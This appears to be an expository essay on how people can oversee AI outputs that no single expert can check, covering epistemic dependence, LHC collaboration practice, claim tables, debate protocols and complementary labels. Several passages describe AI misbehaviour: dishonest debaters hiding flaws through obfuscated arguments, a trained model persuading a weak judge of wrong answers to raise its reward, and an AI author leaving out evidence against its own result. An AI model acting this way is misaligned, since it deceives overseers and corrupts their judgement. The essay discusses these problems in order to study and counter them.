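# Overseeing AI output that no single human expert can fully check

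## The problem, and why scientific collaborations are a guide to it

AI systems now write analyses, engineering designs and mathematical proofs that no single expert can fully check. An output may draw on more specialties than any one person has learned, or run to more pages than anyone could read. People usually decide whether to rely on expert work by showing it to someone who knows the subject, but for these outputs no such person exists. Large scientific collaborations have faced a similar problem for decades, because they publish results that no single member fully understands. To do this safely, they divide the review among specialists, hide the result until they have settled the method, derive it again by a separate route, and sometimes plant a fake signal to see whether anyone catches it.

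In particle physics, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations, which run two of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, have more than 3,000 physicists each, and many papers in the field have more than 3,000 authors, according to Junk and Lyons (2021), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*. Producing a single number in such a paper takes many steps. Protons collide in the detector about a billion times a second, and the recording system can keep at most a thousand of those events. A set of algorithms called the trigger chooses which to keep, and the rest are lost. Other programs turn the detector's electronic signals, which in ATLAS arrive through some 100 million channels, into particle tracks. Physicists then select the events relevant to their question, usually with machine learning, and fit statistical models to them. An author who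 had to defend every step would need help from colleagues. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) argues that, increasingly, no member of a scientific team is in a position to vouch for the whole result.

An AI output reached the same position on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published no readable paper. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) compares the proof to the ATLAS papers and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem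 is true".

The Riemann proof is an easy case in one respect, because programs could check it. No program can check, for example, an AI-written safety assessment of a chemical plant, which mixes chemistry, metallurgy, control software and medicine. People who each understand only part of the assessment have to check it.

### Breadth, volume and difficulty

An AI output can exceed its checker in breadth, when it spans more fields than the checker knows; in volume, when there is too much of it to check; or in difficulty, when the reasoning is beyond any expert, even those in exactly the right field. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) expect problems of both breadth and difficulty, with future solutions "too technical or too cross-disciplinary for any single human to verify comprehensively". Their example of breadth is a cardiologist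 who may be sure that a patient has no heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

A checker who understands every line can still have too much to check. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof alone poses the same problem, since its written version runs to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had first said 250,000 pages but later called that figure a joke. The proof is also broad, though only within one field. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

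Difficulty is harder to judge. Koskinen borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process essentially opaque to someone if that person, given human limits, could never know everything that matters about it. Ordinary opacity goes away with study, but the two kinds can look alike for a while, so some AI output that seems too difficult to check may just not have been studied enough yet. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and that human experts have since unpacked the proof.

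The main subject here is breadth, because dividing the work can solve that problem. If a checker lacks a specialty, someone who has it can check that part. Volume and difficulty complicate this. A specialist who receives 400 pages will probably check only a sample, and if no one in the specialty can follow the reasoning in a part, that part has no competent checker, however well the rest is divided.

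### Depending on what others know

The LHC author is in a position philosophers call epistemic dependence, which means relying on another person's reasons for a belief without being able to assess those reasons oneself. The current discussion of it goes back to Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985).

Hardwig considers two people, A and B, and a proposition p. A has done the research and has evidence for p. B has none, but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe p too. He says these reasons are evidence that A has carried out the inquiry the question calls for, not evidence for p itself. The case for p grows no stronger when B learns of A's work, and a chain of people vouching for one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

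Hardwig then takes the hardest case, in which B has not done the inquiry, could never do it, cannot weigh A's evidence and perhaps cannot even follow it. He still counts B's belief as rational, chiefly because denying this has an odd consequence. People in a complex culture collectively know far more than any one of them could check, so if rational belief required first-hand evidence, each person's beliefs would become less rational as the culture learned more. If B read up on the subject and decided alone, B would probably reach a cruder belief than the expert's. B can ask other experts about A, but would then have to rely on them too.

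Hardwig grants that B will sometimes trust a false or mistaken expert. He also allows B to refuse to defer if A has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for a colleague. He observes that such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to peers, because a peer can test the argument itself. This is a reason to have at least one peer examine every part of a work.

His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, on how often a beam of photons produces particles containing charm quarks. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to him. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five groups by geography, looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that showed charm. Many of the 99 would not know how the team arrived at a given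 number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require.

Hardwig boils the situation down to a scheme:

- A knows m.
- B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

Nobody in this group has seen all the evidence for p, and Hardwig considers two readings of who knows it. On the first, D and E know p vicariously, without holding the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. On the second, the community of A to E knows p, although no member does. The second reading keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence, but it requires a knower who is not a person. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, though he allows that the second may be easier to accept. The Stanford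 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) interprets him as unhappy with both.

The scheme is useful to anyone who has to organise a check, whichever reading is right. A and B must be right about their own parts, and the "if" statements must also hold. Whoever supplies an "if" statement relies on a colleague for its premise. C may be right that m implies o and still misunderstand what A established.

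How well C can guard against that depends on how much C understands of A's work. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, calls a scientist opaquely dependent on a colleague if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work herself or to assess it in any depth. If she has the expertise but left the work to someone else, her dependence is translucent. Many real cases fall between the two. Even translucent dependence allows only a partial check, as Jebeile (2018) explains in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity*, because a scientist can judge the measurements that a colleague shows her but still has to assume that he took them properly. Under opaque dependence she has no check and can only assume that he is honest and competent.

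Jebeile illustrates the distinction with the Herschel Space Observatory, a telescope that operated from 2009 to 2013. An operations centre first processed its raw data, then a science centre did a general reduction, which simplifies the data and corrects errors. The teams in charge of each instrument did a second reduction, and astronomers made their own corrections before analysing anything. Anyone who cannot judge the data from the previous stage will build on its errors, which then end up in the finished images. A mission's limited life also leaves less time to go back and ask questions. Jebeile's best case is that each person knows enough to assess the parts her own work depends on. This requires much less than understanding the whole, but Jebeile still presents it as an ideal.

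Wagenknecht's terms also apply to AI outputs. If the only problem is that an output is too long to check, dependence on it is translucent, because the checker could judge any given page if they had time. If it covers several fields, some passages are opaque to one checker but translucent to another, which is why adding a second specialist helps. If it is too difficult for any expert, it is opaque to everyone.

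Uygun Tunc (2021), in *Collective scientific knowledge without a collective subject*, considers when a result that no one person fully grasps deserves belief. The paper objects to the existing answers, that only the collective knows what a collaboration found or that nobody does, because either would mean that no individual learns anything from the most successful research there is. Uygun Tunc proposes that a collaboration produces knowledge and that individuals can come to possess it on two conditions. The distributed research process must reliably produce evidence, and a reliable distributed process of criticism must scrutinise that evidence.

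With an AI output, the first condition concerns the system that wrote it, and the second concerns the people and tools that check it. The first is hard to establish where it matters most, because a good record on problems with known answers is weak evidence of how the system will do on problems whose answers nobody can check. Criticism therefore matters more than it does in a scientific collaboration, where the critics have usually done similar work and know how it tends to go wrong.

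### Scalable oversight and the single judge

AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, a term that covers methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their human supervisors at the task. In debate, probably the best-known method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks one. Recursive reward modelling uses trained models for part of the judging, in a hierarchy that ultimately relies on human judgement. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews all three and finds it too early to rank them for AI agents in practical use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether the main proposals work on research tasks that are hard to grade clearly.

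Most of the experiments give one judge one question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about earlier debate experiments. Experimenters seem to use this design because they want to know how much a stronger system's help can improve a weaker supervisor's judgment. They can measure that cleanly when one judge chooses between two answers, one of them known to be right. The design also suits training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate improves the label a weak judge uses to reward a stronger model, and one judge is enough to produce a label. These experiments study judges who lack ability, so they bear mostly on difficulty and include hardly any judges who are as able as anyone but trained in the wrong field.

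Responsibility is another reason to keep to one supervisor. The technical scheme in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) could accommodate several supervisors, but the paper considers only one because its analysis of who is responsible does not extend easily to shared oversight.

Carro and colleagues tested groups of judges as well as individuals. They showed non-experts short debates between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technical developments, after giving about half of the judges a wrong idea of the topic. Individual accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When the researchers combined several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups that discussed the question after the debate did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. But every member of a group judged the same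 question, as on a jury. Voting can cancel out some individual mistakes, but it cannot supply a specialty that all the members lack.

Yin and colleagues come closer to dividing the work by expertise. Their protocol sends each multiple-choice question to a randomly chosen specialist, who decides only whether the one option in their field is the answer. But only one specialist sees each question, and the combined judgements estimate how often a system is right over many questions, rather than whether one long document is right. The scientific collaborations have had much more practice with the separate problem of how several people, each of whom understands a different part, should jointly judge a single output.

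### When nobody made the part

In Hardwig's scheme the chain ends with A and B, who did the work and hold the evidence. At the LHC, too, a physicist who doubts a number can ask the colleague who calibrated that part of the detector or wrote that fit what she assumed and what she tried first. For parts of an AI output, there may be no such person. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof for months, yet it is doubtful that he grasps all of it; McBurnett quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". By Torres's account, most of OpenAI's 377 results came from one prompt each, and typing a prompt does not give a person the evidence for the result.

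Koskinen argues that opaque AI systems break the system of trust on which science relies. Scientists depend on work they cannot fully check, and they manage this by trusting the colleagues who did it. Trust in this sense can be placed only in someone who could betray it and who answers for the work. Scientists can still use instruments they don't understand, as long as somebody else understands them and takes responsibility for them, much as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. But nobody, including the developers, fully understands how an opaque AI system reaches its results, so a scientist who uses one has nobody to trust for that part of the work.

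*Of opaque oracles*, a reply in the journal *Synthese*, disputes that scientists need such trust. Its example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. On this view, scientists may rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have run tests that convincingly establish its reliability for the use in question. That seems right for AlphaFold2, which does one job repeatedly and whose predictions laboratories can compare with measured structures. It helps less with a one-off AI analysis spanning six fields, when nobody has similar analyses with known answers to test the system on.

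Such an analysis has an advantage over a bare prediction because a specialist can examine its written argument without knowing how the model works inside. However, while a physicist who reviews a colleague's section adds a second judgement to the author's, a specialist who reviews a section written by an AI system may be the first person to examine the evidence for it. Everyone who later relies on the section then depends on that one review.

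## Splitting the work into parts that specialists can check

A specialist may be the first person to examine the evidence for a passage, so whoever organises the checking has to know exactly which statements each review covers. A claim table records this by listing everything an output asserts or assumes, along with the specialties each entry requires and the people who will check it.

### Building a claim table

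Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to design software that chooses each patient's dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. The software reads the patient's age, weight and blood tests, predicts how fast the kidneys will clear the drug, and sends a dose to an infusion pump. The AI system delivers the code, a statistical model, a specification for the pump and a long report in which it argues that all of it is safe. Checking this takes pharmacology, statistics, software, device engineering and nursing, and nobody at the hospital knows all five.

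The organiser first goes through the output and lists, one per row, each claim that must be true for the system to be safe. The report states some of these claims outright, for example that the pump delivers within 5% of the set rate, and assumes others, for example that nurses draw blood at the scheduled time. Each claim should be narrow enough for somebody to answer yes or no. A programmer can check that the software ignores kidney tests more than 24 hours old, but "the software is safe" is too broad for anyone to check. In this example the organiser lists 60 claims.

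The table then needs a column for what each claim depends on, such as other claims, a data set or a published study. If a pharmacologist later rejects the formula for kidney clearance, this column shows which other claims need rechecking. A claim with nothing in the column is an assumption, and somebody has to decide whether it is reasonable.

It is easy to mark a claim with the wrong specialties, because a claim that needs several can sound as if it belongs to one. Suppose a nurse draws a blood sample late. The kidneys have had longer to clear the drug, so the sample contains less of it, and the software may respond by raising the dose. Checking a claim that this can do no harm takes three specialists, even though it sounds like a nursing matter. A nurse knows how late samples tend to be, a programmer can say how the software records the time, and a pharmacologist can say whether the higher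 dose would hurt anyone.

Of the 60 claims, 42 need one specialty, 14 need two and 4 need three. The obvious way to assign checkers is to give each claim to the specialist closest to it. That leaves 18 claims, or 30%, that nobody can fully check. Four of the invented rows show how this happens:

| Claim | Depends on | Specialties needed | Cells left empty with one checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. The formula predicts how fast the kidneys clear the drug | Published studies | Pharmacology | None |
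| 23. The software ignores kidney tests more than 24 hours old | The code | Software | None |
| 31. The pump carries out every dose the software sends | Claim 23, the pump's manual | Device engineering, software | Software |
| 52. A late blood sample cannot lead to a harmful dose | Claims 7 and 23 | Nursing, software, pharmacology | Software, pharmacology |

The claims need 42 + (14 × 2) + (4 × 3) = 82 judgements. Assigning one checker to each claim provides only 60, which leaves 22 cells empty. The gap is easy to miss because a list with all 60 claims ticked would look complete. Five people, one from each specialty, could fill every cell if each judged all the claims that touch their field. However, each could vouch only for their own field's part of a shared claim, and faults can still arise between the parts. Sometimes the hospital employs nobody with the right training to fill a cell,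 and it then has to find someone outside or drop the feature that the claim is about.

### Certifying shared parts once

Some claims support many others. The kidney formula might support a dozen of the 60, and the hospital may also use it in software for other drugs. The LHC experiments have the same problem on a much larger scale. One analysis may need collisions that produced an electron, several jets (sprays of particles) and some missing energy, but the detector misidentifies some electrons and mismeasures some jets, and its condition changes over time. Junk and Lyons explain that the collaborations set up working groups to measure these errors, so that each team doesn't have to do it separately. One group may work only on identifying jets that come from bottom quarks, while another calibrates the identification and energy of electrons. The collaboration reviews each group's results and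 uncertainties much as it reviews a physics result, and then every analysis can use them.

This saves work and also reduces bias. A physicist hoping to find a new particle could unknowingly choose the calibration that makes the signal look larger. A dedicated group has less opportunity to do so because it has to supply the same calibration to everyone, including colleagues with no interest in that signal. The hospital could likewise have its pharmacists approve the kidney formula for all the software that uses it, instead of leaving the decision to the team waiting to launch the dosing system.

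A certificate covers only the version that the group examined. Once physicists have measured how well an algorithm performs, any change to it invalidates the calibration, so the collaborations freeze each software release and require users to specify which one they want. This matters more when an AI system wrote the component, since it can rewrite the code in seconds. Users can also misapply a sound component, for example by forgetting a calibration factor, which Junk and Lyons list among the simple mistakes that internal review often catches. The claim table therefore needs one row for the formula and another for its use in this system. A mistake that gets past the calibration group will reach every analysis at once, which is a good reason to review the group's work as strictly as a discovery.

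### Checking one step at a time

AI safety researchers have studied dividing checking among people as part of factored cognition, the idea of breaking intellectual work into pieces small enough that a person can do or check each one with little context. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell whether its conclusion was true.

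The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if all true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step. The researchers accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

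When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. However, the researchers chose the passing marks for these figures after seeing the data, and other marks gave very different results. At three settings, the share of accepted claims that were true ranged from 60% to 90%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, even when it was false.

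At one of the less favourable settings, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of these, the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. For example, one argument concluded that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None established that he was excited because of the politics, and in fact he was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing.

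Missing context also caused problems. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review, but the clues were scattered through it. In eight of the nine cases, the individual steps were also too complex for the judges. Smaller steps would reduce that complexity but remove more context. A claim table involves the same tradeoff, so specialists should have access to the whole output even when they are responsible for only a few rows. The experiment was small, and its judges were not specialists, who would presumably notice more of what was missing in their own fields.

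### Who should write the table

The AI system that produced an output can write a useful draft of its claim table in minutes. But anything the system overlooked in the design is likely to be missing from the table, and the system may also leave out something that would count against it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent doing a social-science project, which might calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then write a paper about the most surprising one. Every sentence in the paper could be true, but a table drawn only from the paper would have no row for the hundreds of discarded comparisons, which are the reason not to believe the result.

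Ought's judges show how poor people can be at noticing such gaps when they look at the rows they have been given. One remedy is to have each specialist, before seeing the AI system's table, list what has to be true for any dosing system to be safe. The pharmacologist would cover the drug, the nurse would cover the ward, and so on. The organiser would then compare these lists with the table and add a row for anything missing. For the invented system, the nurse might list that staff sometimes stop the pump to move a patient, which the AI system's report never mentions. A second AI system could suggest more rows cheaply, though it may well miss the same things as the first.

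### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate is another way to find what an author has left out. It rewards a second AI system for persuading the judge that the first one is wrong, which gives the second system a reason to look for omissions. The two systems can also break a dispute down until only a narrow question remains.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system proposes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function step by step, and the second objects to a single step, which relies on a code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number and need not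 understand the rest of the change. This helps when the judges are specialists, because a dispute that began in one field can end with a question that someone in another field can settle quickly. An argument about a vancomycin dose, for example, might end with a question about the pump's settings, which a device engineer can look up.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is a theoretical study of how few bits of a debate a judge must inspect to decide a yes-or-no mathematical function correctly. The number is very small, which suggests that people could oversee complex tasks with few judgements of their own.

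All this assumes that the critic can find the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can prevent that, which is now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater splits a false claim into many steps, at least one of which is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in experiments.

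A debate about prime numbers illustrates the problem. If a very large number is the product of two large primes, a quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but cannot say which one without factoring the number. If she picks a range to challenge, her opponent divides it into ten smaller ranges.

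An honest debater in this position can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct, so the judge learns little from it. Picking steps at random does not help much either. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes three levels deep, the critic may have to find one bad step among 1,000.

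A claim table can have a similar weakness even if everyone is honest. Suppose each of the 60 claims about the dosing system has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The specialists could truthfully report that they were 99% sure of each row, but the chance that at least one row is wrong would still be 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 45%.

### Prover-estimator debate

One earlier protocol avoided obfuscation by making the author write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge, but this gives up the brevity that made debate attractive. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the argument short and changes what the critic has to do. The critic becomes an estimator, who only has to say how likely each step is to be true. The author is called the prover. The debate goes as follows:

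1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way and continue until they reach a question that a person can judge directly.

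The prover gains points by correctly predicting which way the estimator is wrong. The estimator's previous probabilities are tested against its new ones in the early rounds and against the human judgement in the last round. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover who exposes the estimator's error late in the debate can make up for earlier losses.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, while maintaining that one of them is false. The prover has to pick one and will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. Since the reward depends on the size of the error, the prover gains very little, even though the estimator hasn't found the false subclaim.

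Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can break the problem, in a sufficiently stable way, into questions it can answer. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average using computing effort comparable to the prover's, even when the argument is obfuscated.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs every subclaim to be right is much less stable. If the safety of the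 dosing system depends on all 60 claims, ρ is 60.

An honest prover may know that an answer is right but have only an unstable argument for it. The protocol rejects such arguments because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Rejecting a right answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but this restriction rules out much of mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. In engineering, the author can often make the argument more stable by changing the design. If the pump cannot deliver a dose above a fixed limit, several claims about its software can be wrong without anyone getting an overdose.

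The theorem is a long way from a working method. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so it cannot be run in practice. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so a table of 60 claims would have to be nested in small groups. The training result guarantees that the prover will answer more than 95% of questions correctly if ε is 1%, but with ρ at 4 and three levels of splitting, it requires that at most one question in 25,600 lack a good enough argument.

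An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are now among the paper's six authors.

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen later designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In this protocol, an author splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. A critic can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which makes the author lose at once, or pursue a subclaim picked at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Suppose the author says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so a random pick has about a one-in-four chance of hitting one. If the author had said 50 of 99, the claim could be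 false because of a single misdescribed paper, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

Over three levels, with ρ at 4, each attempt gives the critic at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 attempts, each ending in one human judgement, would catch it with 95% probability, whereas the full argument could have 99<sup>3</sup> endpoints, or nearly a million. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgements only as answers to questions. Both protocols assume those answers are correct, so specialists who misjudge the final question would undermine either one.

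### Tests of debate in 2026

The experiments published in 2026 used simpler forms of debate, without estimators or stability checks, but they do show when an opponent helps a judge. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people judged more accurately after a debate, but hearing a single AI advocate for one answer did not help them (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Reading a well-argued defence of an AI output is therefore a poor substitute for hearing the case against it. The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

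*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a reason for such differences. In its tests on programming and logic problems, a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of AI models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the problems had answers that a program could verify.

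Models can also learn to exploit the judges that score them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though the critiques lost some detail and clarity.

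These results support adding one short objection from an AI critic to each row of a claim table and requiring the specialist to test it. If the critic objects that the kidney formula fails for patients over 80, the pharmacologist should work out the doses for a few such patients before accepting or dismissing the objection.

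## What a specialist can vouch for

A cardiologist who rules out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have is giving a complementary label, which identifies a wrong answer but not the right one.

Many cells in a claim table will hold judgements that cover only one specialist's field. For example, one claim might be that the pump carries out every dose the software sends. If the device engineer knows that the pump ignores commands while its alarm is sounding, she can reject the claim without knowing anything about the software. If she finds nothing wrong with the pump, the claim could still be false, because the software might send doses in a format that the pump misreads. One specialist's rejection is therefore enough to reject the whole claim, but an approval covers only that specialist's field. The table needs separate marks for "this is true" and "nothing in my field contradicts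 this", because a plain tick could mean either.

### Estimating accuracy from rejections

Yin and colleagues found a way to measure how often an AI system is right, mostly from specialists' rejections of possible answers. Their protocol needs multiple-choice questions with K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. Suppose the questions are patients' files and the four possible answers are a heart disease, a lung disease, a skin disease and a blood disease. For each file, the organiser picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the disease in their field is the right answer. If the specialist says yes, the organiser knows the right answer, which is called a full label. If the specialist says no, the organiser knows only that this answer is wrong, which is called a complementary label. The AI system answers the same questions, and nobody needs to know the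 right answers in advance.

The random choice gives every wrong answer the same chance of being the one a specialist rejects. If specialists chose which answer to reject, they would probably pick the most obviously wrong one. The AI system would usually have avoided that answer too, so the system would look more accurate than it is.

Let A be the share of questions that the AI system gets right, and q the share of rejected answers that it avoided. Whenever the system is right, it has avoided the rejected answer. Whenever it is wrong, it has given one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the specialist rejected that particular one is 1/(K − 1). The share of rejected answers that the system gave is therefore

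1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible answers, this is A = 3q − 2. If the specialists reject 1,000 answers and the AI system had given 100 of them, then q is 0.9 and A is 0.70. The 100 errors that the specialists caught imply about 300 errors in total, because a random draw from the three wrong answers matches the system's wrong answer one time in three.

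This makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of q is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.0095, which the formula triples to about 0.028. With 1,000 full labels, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 0.014. An estimate based on rejections would usually be within 6 percentage points of the system's true accuracy, compared with 3 for one based on full labels.

To work out how many rejections are worth one full label, compare the variances, which are the squares of the standard errors. With n<sub>c</sub> rejections the variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n<sub>c</sub>, and with n<sub>o</sub> full labels it is A(1 − A)/n<sub>o</sub>. They are equal when

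n<sub>c</sub> = (1 + (K − 2)/A) n<sub>o</sub>.

In the example, that comes to about 3.9 rejections per full label. The ratio rises with the number of possible answers and falls as the system becomes more accurate. With 16 possible answers and a system that is right 22% of the time, it takes more than 60 rejections to match one full label.

Even so, rejections can be worth collecting if a full label requires four specialists to agree on a diagnosis. The protocol also produces some full labels, since a specialist drawn at random from the four is the right one a quarter of the time. About 1,333 files would give 1,000 rejections and 333 full labels. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the rejections and the full labels, giving more weight to the more precise one. In this case, that would reduce the standard error to about 0.019.

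### Experiments with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues simulated all the specialists in their experiments. They used data sets with known answers and generated the rejections from the answer keys, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake.

On medical exam questions with four options, the estimated accuracy of the model GPT-5-nano was 92.9% using 300 full labels and 92.7% using 300 rejections, compared with 92.7% on the whole data set. Rejections did less well on a general test with ten options, where their estimate typically varied by 8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for full labels.

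Two other data sets come closer to divided expertise. In one, a model sorts medical abstracts by type of disease. In the other, it sorts Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries, each of which could have its own analyst. For every full label, the researchers used one fewer rejection than there were categories, which meant 15 for the financial reports.

| Data set | Full labels | Rejections only | Both combined |
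|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |
| Financial reports (496) | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
| Financial reports (3,269) | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |

The figures after the ± signs are average standard deviations. Rejections alone were nearly useless for the smaller set of financial reports, as the cost formula would predict for 16 options and a weak model. Adding the rejections to the full labels still improved precision a little in all three cases.

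Yin and colleagues also used rejections to improve AI systems. ADAS and AFlow are programs that search for good ways to organise a language model's work, such as having it list the key medical facts in an abstract before it chooses a disease. The programs normally score each candidate design against known answers, but Yin and colleagues had them use rejections instead. The resulting designs beat seven handmade ones. The best scored 47.2% on a set of very hard science questions, 88.1% on mathematics and 68.9% on the medical abstracts.

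These results are noisier than they look. The researchers ran each search twice, once with q as the score and once with the corrected estimate of A, and reported the better result. ADAS reached 61.6% on the medical abstracts with q and 67.8% with the corrected estimate, but on the science questions it reached 47.2% with q and 42.4% with the corrected estimate. The correction is a straight-line formula, so it cannot change which of several designs scores best on the same labels. Gaps of five or six points therefore suggest that luck strongly affects the search, or that the programs respond to the size of a score as well as to the ranking.

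### When the assumptions fail

The formula for A is correct if its assumptions hold. A simulation built from answer keys makes them hold, so it doesn't show whether they would hold in a hospital.

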